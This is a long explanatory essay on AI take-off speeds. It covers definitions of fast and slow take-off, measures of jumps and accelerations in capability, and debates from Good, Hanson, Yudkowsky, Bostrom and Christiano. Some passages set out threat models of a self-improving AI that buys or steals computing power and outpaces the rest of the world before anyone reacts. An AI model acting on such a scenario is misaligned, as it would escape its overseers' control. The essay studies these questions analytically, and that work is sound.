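# Fast and slow AI take-off: sudden jumps in capability, how they spread, and whether AI progress is predictable

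## What fast and slow take-off mean

An AI take-off is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI that far surpasses them. Writers have argued since the 1960s about whether it would take decades or days. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons why the speed matters. A faster take-off leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but do not yet threaten anyone. Advances also have less time to spread around the world, so one developer or state is more likely to dominate the rest.

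For decades, the debate over fast and slow take-off rested only on arguments and analogies. Participants now also have several years of measurements of real models, and part of the debate is about whether AI progress follows a trend and whether anyone can forecast it. People on both sides often talk past each other because "fast or slow?" combines three questions.

### Duration, trend and concentration

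The distinction between fast and slow take-off involves three questions: how long the take-off lasts, whether it departs from the earlier trend, and whether a single developer goes through it ahead of everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano opened *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread widely. This contrast combines the second and third questions, and the labels "fast" and "slow" add the first.

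A take-off's length, its smoothness and how far it concentrates power can vary independently. A commenter on the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes how a take-off could be short without any break in trend. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and a vastly superhuman one takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. Developers who enlarge their training runs at a regular pace might cross that gap in a year. A sudden breakthrough could spread to rival laboratories within weeks if the method leaked, while smooth progress could leave one company far ahead if its lead compounded. Another commenter thinks concentration is the distinction worth keeping, since people who explain why speed matters so often end up talking about power.

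The *timeline* is the date at which take-off happens, which is separate from its speed. Someone can expect a take-off that lasts only a few months but not expect it until 2080.

### Three ways to time a take-off

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly exceeding humanity's combined intellect. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

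Christiano defines take-off speed by growth in the world economy, which avoids having to judge what counts as intelligent. World output now doubles roughly every twenty years. He calls a take-off slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. In a slow take-off, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Davidson adapts this test by using the ratio between successive doubling times, and calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. For example, if the doubling times are 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. By his figures, every doubling since 1913 had a ratio below 2, so a ratio of 4 would be more than twice any in that period.

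Economic output lags behind AI capability and only partly reflects it, though. In Davidson's own growth model, unlimited intellectual labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay the same, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. He therefore prefers to measure what AI could do. He weights each cognitive task by the share of all pay that people earned doing it in 2020, then measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of that work and AI that could automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would pay for itself, that organisations could adopt it within a year if they gave it priority, and that there would be enough computing power to replace all the workers concerned.

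Even with this measure, the estimated speed of take-off depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Davidson's companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), gives about a 25% chance of a take-off under one year when counting tasks across the whole economy, but only about 10% when counting just the tasks of AI research. He expects AI research to be automated early, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, the take-off within AI research would already be well under way.

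An imagined timeline shows how much the definitions differ. In year 0, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Firms put it to work, and world output doubles between year 0 and year 8, then again between year 8 and year 12. At the start of year 12, AI reaches human level on every cognitive task. Three days later it is vastly superhuman, and output doubles again within the year. In a second version, the only difference is that regulators keep AI out of the economy until year 12, so output grows at its usual 3% a year until then and doubles in the year after.

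| Definition | AI in use from year 0 | AI kept out until year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Fast (three days) | Fast (three days) |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Slow | Fast |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Twelve years | Twelve years |

The AI is identical in both columns. The result of Christiano's test can change even without a regulator, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. If the AI sector starts at 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the other 99% stays constant, total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, having never doubled before, so the take-off counts as fast even though the technology made no sudden jump.

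### Why "slow" misleads

The essay on the "terrible term" argues that a slow take-off may take less time, and leave less time to prepare, than a fast one, though most people who hear the name assume the opposite. In a smooth take-off, useful but limited AI helps build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Davidson similarly finds that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster take-off means a later arrival, because the earlier systems help less.

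The essay proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Some readers weren't convinced, because "smooth" also sounds as though ordinary people could keep up. One objected to all such pairs, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This reader suggested giving a start, an end and a number instead. That seems the best advice, and when an author gives a threshold, it is better to quote it than to translate it into a label. "Fast" and "slow" are still useful as general labels if they describe different things. A *fast* take-off is too short for institutions to respond while it happens. In a *slow* take-off, weaker systems transform the world before the strongest arrive. A take-off can be both, as in the first column of the table.

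### Jumps and accelerations

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures its size in years of progress gained at once:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. If a field stalls for a century and then makes all its overdue progress in a day, the discontinuity is zero, because the field has only caught up with its old trend.

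AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump "moderate" if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of the past trend, "large" if it is 100 years or more ahead, and "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend is assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ship sizes followed an exponential curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The thresholds also suit technologies with long histories better than modern language models, which have a usable record of only a few years. An AI system could arrive nine years early and be a great surprise, yet still fall short of "moderate".

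An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose capability has been rising by 10 points a year. A sudden jump of 30 points puts it three years ahead of trend, and if it then resumes its old rate, its lead over the old trend stays at 30 points. If progress instead accelerates to 20 points a year, the lead starts at zero and grows by 10 points a year, reaching 30 points after three years and 100 after ten.

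An acceleration is worse for a forecaster than a jump, because the error from extrapolating the old trend grows every year instead of staying the same size. Early on, it is hard to know which has happened. In this example, both lines reach the same height after three years, so someone with only that one new data point could not tell them apart. To deal with this, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new one after two in a row.

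Real cases can combine a jump with a change in the rate of progress. When the Fairey Delta 2 jet broke the airspeed record in 1956, AI Impacts found a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, after which records rose by 129 miles per hour each year instead of 16. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same combination when models that reason step by step before answering appeared in 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to data from OpenAI and found a clearer change in rate. OpenAI's models had been improving by 0.022 a year on this measure, but from February 2026 they improved by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

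### What the graphs measure

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. The loss would be 1.39 if *p* were always one quarter, and 0.69 if it were always one half. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the loss. It would be 4 and 2 in these examples, as if the model were choosing among four or two equally likely words.

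In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare models by their loss, which measures how poorly they predict text. He argues that predicting text well means compressing it well, and that most of what a finished model can do comes from that process. But loss covers only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve science problems. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the score changes with the training data and the way text is cut into fragments, which makes models from different companies hard to compare. He also observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,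 nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was still far more capable because of the training stages that loss leaves out.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, instead measures what finished models can do. A benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once models answer nearly everything on it correctly, so Epoch AI, a research institute, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Results from models that took the same two tests show which test is harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores about 137, and its o3, from the following April, scores about 147. The points have no natural unit, and progress that is steady on a logarithmic scale is exponential on an ordinary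 one, so the same models' progress can be described as either "constant" or "accelerating" depending on the scale.

*Effective compute* measures what goes into a model by multiplying the computation used in training by the efficiency gained from better methods. Ten times the computation, with methods four times as efficient, gives forty times the effective compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated such gains in small experiments that combined public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same amount of computation provided about 44 times as much effective compute at the end of the period as at the start.

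An *overhang* is a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a jump once some barrier is removed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that an overhang could explain the corner in OpenAI's loss curve. On this account, the company struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining, then fixed the problem and within months applied the research and spare computing power it had built up in that time. If so, part of the steep stretch comes from using up this backlog and will not last. The curve's shape alone cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

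### Lag, spread and adoption

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given date. A follower's *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching some level and the follower reaching it. When progress accelerates, a follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag stays the same. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on the ECI, the rate Epoch AI measured from September 2024, and a follower trails it by 7 points, a lag of six months. If both then doubled their pace and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would widen to 14 points.

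*Spread* means that research advances pass from one developer or country to another. This can happen through published papers or when staff change jobs. Some developers also release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called *distillation*. *Adoption* is the use of AI in the economy. A country whose hospitals and banks all rent a foreign model has high adoption but may be unable to build such a model itself, while another country may have a laboratory close to the frontier and an economy that barely uses its products.

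Davidson similarly distinguishes a take-off in capabilities from a take-off in impact. He guessed that the share of cognitive tasks AI could do would rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, but that the share it was actually used for would take about ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, if the systems were safe. Habit, caution and resistance from threatened workers would slow adoption. He expected much less delay in AI research, where developers can use their own systems immediately. Weak economic statistics are therefore poor evidence that no take-off has begun.

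### What "steady, predictable progress" claims

The claim that AI progress is steady and predictable can be tested by fitting a simple curve to a broad measure of frontier capability, using only data up to some date. If the claim is true, the curve will predict the next six or twelve months roughly correctly, and new fits will keep doing so as the date moves forward. Epoch AI tests curves in this way. The claim allows a very short take-off, because progress can be fast and still follow a simple curve. A robust discontinuity would count against it, as would a lasting change of slope that the fitted curve did not include. If someone had correctly forecast the date and size of an acceleration, progress would be predictable but not steady. Progress could also be predictable on the broad measure but not on anything else. When OpenAI published its loss curve, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked,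 in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, a government learns little from a good forecast of the loss about when models will be able to break into a power grid.

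## The first theories of an intelligence explosion, 1965–2014

The case for a fast take-off began as an argument about feedback, when nobody yet had a trend in AI capability to extrapolate. If machines can design machines, progress in AI may speed up further progress. Between 1965 and 2014, a few writers tried to work out whether this loop would accelerate or die out, and whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

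### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument takes up a single paragraph, and in steps it goes like this:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
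2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than they are.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Once someone has built the first machine, the argument up to this point is hard to fault. But an endless series of better machines need not be an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than its designer but takes twice as long to design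 as the one before. If the first takes a year to design, the tenth takes 512 years.

Good therefore has to assume as well that each improvement makes the next one easy enough. The philosopher David Chalmers called one version of this assumption the "proportionality thesis" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). The thesis is that, within some class of systems, a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

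In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe in an intelligence explosion, because ideas usually get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies added more labour and capital as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue, citing a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

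The chip figures are weaker evidence against Good's argument than they seem. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity about three million times, while the research effort needed to keep that pace rose about eighteenfold. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, their effort might have grown much faster than the difficulty did. But chip research also needs factories and experiments, which don't multiply just because the researchers do. Whether falling research productivity would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much of the research effort the improved machines can supply, which economists tried to model mathematically in 2023–2025.

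Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his error is little evidence about how quickly AI would advance once such a machine existed. He also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted both remarks in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a 1993 essay that helped bring the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide public.

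### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about an intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They used the word "foom" for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. The two debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to depend on a few deep insights into how to build a mind. A team that had them could build an AI able to rewrite its own software, and each rewrite would make it better at the next. The AI could also buy or steal more computing power without waiting for new chip factories. He doubted that rivals could keep up by borrowing parts, because AIs built to different designs would have trouble using each other's knowledge and skills. A small project might then overtake the rest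 of the world before others had time to react.

Hanson thought no such handful of insights existed. He expected an AI's abilities to come from many tools, methods and pieces of knowledge, most of them made by others. Projects would trade, copy and leak these, so each project's progress would depend mainly on everyone else's. He also asked why the explosion argument did not apply to earlier tools that help people make better tools. *Superintelligence 6* (Katja Grace, 2014) recalls his example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

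An example shows why Hanson expected projects that work alone to lose. Suppose ten projects each find enough improvements to get 2% better each month. If they share everything, all ten improve by about 22% a month and are nearly eleven times better after a year. A project that neither shares nor borrows is only 27% better. To keep pace alone, it would have to find improvements ten times as fast as any of the others. Yudkowsky in effect replied that a self-improving AI would find improvements that fast.

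Hanson still expected a fast transition. In 1998 he modeled what would happen if computers could run copies of human minds and so do any human job, and concluded that the world economy would double in a matter of months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether that growth would be spread across the economy or concentrated in one place.

This was already a dispute about how fast advances spread. Hanson could be right that secrets leak within a month and still be wrong that nobody gets far ahead, because the same lag leaves a wider gap when the leader improves faster. With a four-week lag, the leader is about 5% more capable than its followers if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every week.

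Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*. He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century, such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. He then imagined two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI is doing most of the work of improving itself.

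The two men returned to the argument in 2017, in posts listed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go at a superhuman level in a few days without studying human games. Yudkowsky thought this supported his side, because a simple design had beaten systems built on a large body of human play. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task and that a general intelligence would need a great many such tools. Language models have since proved far more general than AlphaGo Zero, without any AI first rewriting itself in isolation. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning generalised earlier and faster than the view he defended in 2008 implied. The question of leaks remains, and evidence on it began to accumulate only after 2020.

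### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to replace the exchange of analogies with a question that economists could work on. He asked what returns an AI gets from *cognitive reinvestment*, which means using its intelligence to become more intelligent, through better algorithms, more computing power or faster hardware. If the returns are high enough, each improvement leads to a bigger one.

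He introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows exponentially if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

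The same *k* can thus mean a slow reaction or a violent one, depending on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky sorted views of AI into three groups along these lines:

- If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems need exponentially more computing for each step forward, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. In that case (using base 2) a million units of work buys about 20 units of improvement, and adding those 20 to the original million buys almost nothing more.
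- If *k* is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI raises the growth rate, but gradually and everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- If *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short, there is an "intelligence explosion". Farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains into the equivalent improvements straight away. Past economic growth would then be a poor guide.

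The evidence for choosing between them was thin. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that intelligence did not seem to become drastically harder to improve, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection, which works very differently from a research team.

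Chess looks like better evidence, since there are decades of measurements, but here too the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Exponential increases in computing power give a chess program only steady gains on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. These gains look like diminishing returns, but Ord explains that Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in it is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

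Fermi could predict when the Chicago reaction would sustain itself because he understood neutrons and uranium. As his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the reading rose and levelled off several times. He then announced that after the next pull it would keep climbing, and it did. Someone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again. A smooth trend in AI is likewise weak evidence against an intelligence explosion if the feedback that would cause one has barely started. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's. He hoped instead that people on each side would write down their assumed returns as curves and say which historical observations would prove those curves wrong.

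### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's version, published the following year, divides the problem in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving an AI. It can come from the AI itself, the project that runs it or the rest of the world. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the AI is to improve. The *crossover* is the point after which the AI contributes more optimisation power than everyone else combined.

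As Grace observes, the equation is true by definition. It gives no predictions without assumptions about how optimisation power and recalcitrance will change. For example, an AI past the crossover might do all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence. If it goes from level 1 to level 2 in twelve months, it can then put in twice the effort, but it must gain twice as much intelligence to double again. These effects cancel, so the time to the next doubling depends only on recalcitrance.

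| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First four doublings take (months) | Time to reach 1,024 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 2 years |
| stays constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| rises by 41% | 12, 17, 24, 34 | about 75 years |
| doubles | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

In the top row, the doublings come so fast that intelligence would become infinite after exactly two years. Ord notes that people who use such equations assume the model will stop fitting before then, and that it can still describe the growth up to that point.

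Bostrom's example resembles the top row. He assumed that steady outside effort had been doubling the system's power every eighteen months, which implies that recalcitrance was falling as the system improved. He then added the AI's own effort from the crossover onward. As Thorstad recounts, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom offered these numbers only as an illustration. They depend on recalcitrance continuing to fall, and the table shows how much the outcome changes if it doesn't.

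He had several reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low around human level:

- Human-level AI might be waiting for one missing insight. When someone finds it, everything else is already in place, and the AI could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.
- An AI might contain a general reasoner that is still worse than its specialised parts. Improving the reasoner makes no visible difference until it overtakes them, after which the whole system improves at the reasoner's pace.
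- The AI might not yet have read what people have written. A system that understood text like a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- There might be a hardware overhang. If the software proves very hard to write while computers keep getting cheaper, then by the time it works there will be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs outnumbering people soon afterwards and running thousands or millions of times faster.

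Bostrom also thought that people might overestimate recalcitrance because they see a huge gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he argued, the gap is tiny, and an AI could cross it in a month. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that this argument, like the one about the general reasoner, shows only how steady progress could be mistaken for a sudden jump. The participant accepted that a missing insight was conceivable, but saw no special reason to expect one in AI more than in any other technology.

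Another commenter in that discussion asked why an AI that could read at great speed would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Language models bore this out by reading an enormous amount of text long before they could match people at most intellectual work. Developers also bought as much hardware as they could at every stage instead of waiting for the software to be finished. The largest overhangs on Bostrom's list were mostly used up before they could cause a jump. Smaller ones can still build up inside a company, and one explanation of OpenAI's recent loss curve assumes that this happened.

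Without the overhangs, the argument depends much more on optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the AI. Bostrom expected an influx of money and talent once an AI looked promising, with the AI's own work later becoming the main source of improvement. Grace chose renewable energy as a test of how much money helps, before seeing the data. Government funding had jumped and then fallen back around 1980, but the pace of technical progress changed surprisingly little, and some measures followed almost straight lines. This is only one example, from a field very different from AI.

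She also doubted that a project would reach the crossover easily. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast, too small a gain to cause an explosion. The feedback is strong only if a project's product does most of the project's own work. In 2014 that was hard to imagine for any company. AI is a better candidate than a search engine because it can learn to write software and run experiments.

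### Is intelligence one quantity?

All these arguments treat intelligence as something that can go up or down by a definite amount. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a review of Bostrom's book. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so its place on a single scale of intelligence is unclear. Davis also doubted that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Elephants, for example, have much bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison.

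*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, says that the argument for an intelligence explosion works without a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers had restated the argument in terms of programming ability. People may build systems that program better than they do, and those systems may build still better programmers. If other kinds of reasoning improve along with programming, they will take off too. Bostrom himself called the single dimension a simplification, and said we would learn nothing about what an AI could do from hearing that its IQ was 6,455.

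I find this reply convincing as a defence of the basic idea, but someone now has to show that gains in programming carry over to other abilities, which MIRI lists as an open question. Speed raises a similar problem. A researcher who thinks a million times faster than a human gets through about 115 years of thought in an hour, but MIRI concedes that if the next discovery requires a particle accelerator, somebody still has to build it. The writer Kevin Kelly's main objection to a fast take-off was that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes.

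Ord gives a more recent reason to expect an AI's abilities to improve unevenly. Much of the latest progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, improvement may level off even with unlimited computing power. An intelligence explosion could then finish in programming and mathematics and still leave an AI below human level at work that nobody knows how to grade.

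## The search for past jumps and the gradualist case, 2018–2021

Early writers on an intelligence explosion mostly asked what would happen once an AI could improve itself. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on take-off speeds was about the years before that. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. It seemed to him that people who expected a fast take-off imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

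### The slightly worse version

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if many people are trying, someone will build it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have almost as large an effect. So before AI makes the economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker AI should make it grow by perhaps 50% a year, and he expected years rather than months to separate the two. He based his test of a slow take-off on this reasoning: whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles over one.

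Christiano's argument relies on competition for profit. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier for an AI that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits for those six months. If enough investors are looking for such opportunities, nobody can make the whole leap at once. Sudden jumps can still happen in neglected fields, but crowded fields should advance smoothly because people there have already tried the obvious improvements.

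In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published his comments with the conversation that followed. He accepted that a world-changing AI would have precursors, but not that they would be almost as useful. He pointed out that the precursor to the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction, was the same pile an hour earlier. He also noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Finally, he doubted that heavy regulation would let weaker AI double economic output at all.

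These examples show that the second premise can fail. But Yudkowsky chose them because it failed in those cases, so they provide little evidence of how often it fails.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered human evolution the best argument for a fast take-off. Humans and chimpanzees diverged just a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. If AI goes through a similar transition, an AI at chimpanzee level will be worth little, and a modest change will enable it to run an economy.

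He answered that natural selection favours survival and reproduction rather than engineering ability. An individual ape gains little by passing on knowledge, however much its distant descendants might benefit. Simple changes that would have made apes far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and pay for them at every stage, so they should find such changes early.

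The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought apes might instead lack advanced culture because culture is of little use to animals that cannot copy each other accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about ten learners, and at 95% it lasts for about twenty. This small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives, so an ability can become valuable abruptly even while the skills behind it improve steadily. Ngo assigned a 40% probability to this explanation, 45% to Christiano's, and the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for other animals to acquire.

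Ngo also doubted that developers would be much better at finding simple improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Developers also train a modern AI on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that more useful abilities follow, rather than designing it in detail. This makes AI development more like natural selection than Christiano's answer implies. Ngo put only a 30% probability on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

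Yudkowsky objected more directly that a fairly small genetic change to an ape brain, however it came about, produced a mind that could handle tasks its ancestors had never met. Such designs therefore exist, and an AI project could stumble on one. This shows that a jump is possible but doesn't make one likely, because developers may first find many systems that generalise less well and still earn a lot of money, as language models have done.

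A week later Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about what had changed in the human brain, in a conversation they published with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. Christiano thought human brains differed from chimpanzee brains mostly in size, with more neurons and routine adjustments. Yudkowsky gave much more weight to better "algorithms". He noted that elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as human ones, so if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have developed human-level intelligence first. Christiano replied that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, and that brains had been growing ever faster in both primates and birds.

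Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument put the better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not necessarily between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not strictly require the later date. This weakens the analogy with AI. If the crucial improvements came earlier, the leap from chimpanzees to humans may have come largely from enlarging a design that already worked, and AI developers enlarge their models in steps.

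### Missing ingredients and thresholds

Christiano also saw no reason to think that human-level AI depended on one missing ingredient, since earlier AI applications had depended little on single insights. When he asked for historical examples, Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. The last of these, a DeepMind system, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. Yudkowsky also named the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano estimated that a well-tuned network of the older kind was only about a factor of three behind the transformer. OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, so on this estimate the new design mattered much less than the increase in spending. Yudkowsky was sceptical of the estimate, though he had not examined it in detail.

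A later defence of the missing-ingredient view, *Foom and doom 1*, argues that progress can be smooth only if a bottleneck that is slow to remove holds it back. A gradualist can say of any single ingredient that the bottleneck will be somewhere else, but cannot say this of every ingredient. Computing power is the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck, because chip factories take a long time to build. But it would not slow down a project that already had enough chips and lacked only the idea.

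Another argument for a jump is that there may be a threshold of universality, above which an AI can learn anything given enough time, while below it some subjects stay out of reach however long it works. Christiano expected developers to cross such a threshold early. He reasoned that if universality is so valuable, they will give up speed and low cost to get it, so the first universal systems will be too slow and clumsy to transform anything. Yudkowsky found it "very plausible" that the first general systems would be weaker than humans. But he thought a company might respond to a promising result by putting a hundred times as much computing power into the project, and he saw no reason why that should take years to work.

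Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-improvement in much the same way. Christiano wrote in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with his nuclear example from 2013, in which a tiny change determines whether the reaction dies away or keeps growing.

In the second conversation, Christiano suggested measuring how long an AI would need to go through an intelligence explosion by itself. He guessed that this time would halve every year. At that rate, it would fall from two years to two hours in about thirteen years, so an AI that needed two years would have finished long before anyone built one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier.

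Cotra gave the clearest summary of this disagreement. An AI like GPT-3 would never get there alone, but at some point a later AI will be able to. Christiano expected the first such AI to take a long time and its successors to take gradually less, while Yudkowsky expected even the first to take a short time.

### Large jumps in the history of technology

Christiano thought history strongly supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts had been checking this kind of claim since 2015. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The group turned some of these into 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as ship size and the greatest height reached by a man-made object, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled.

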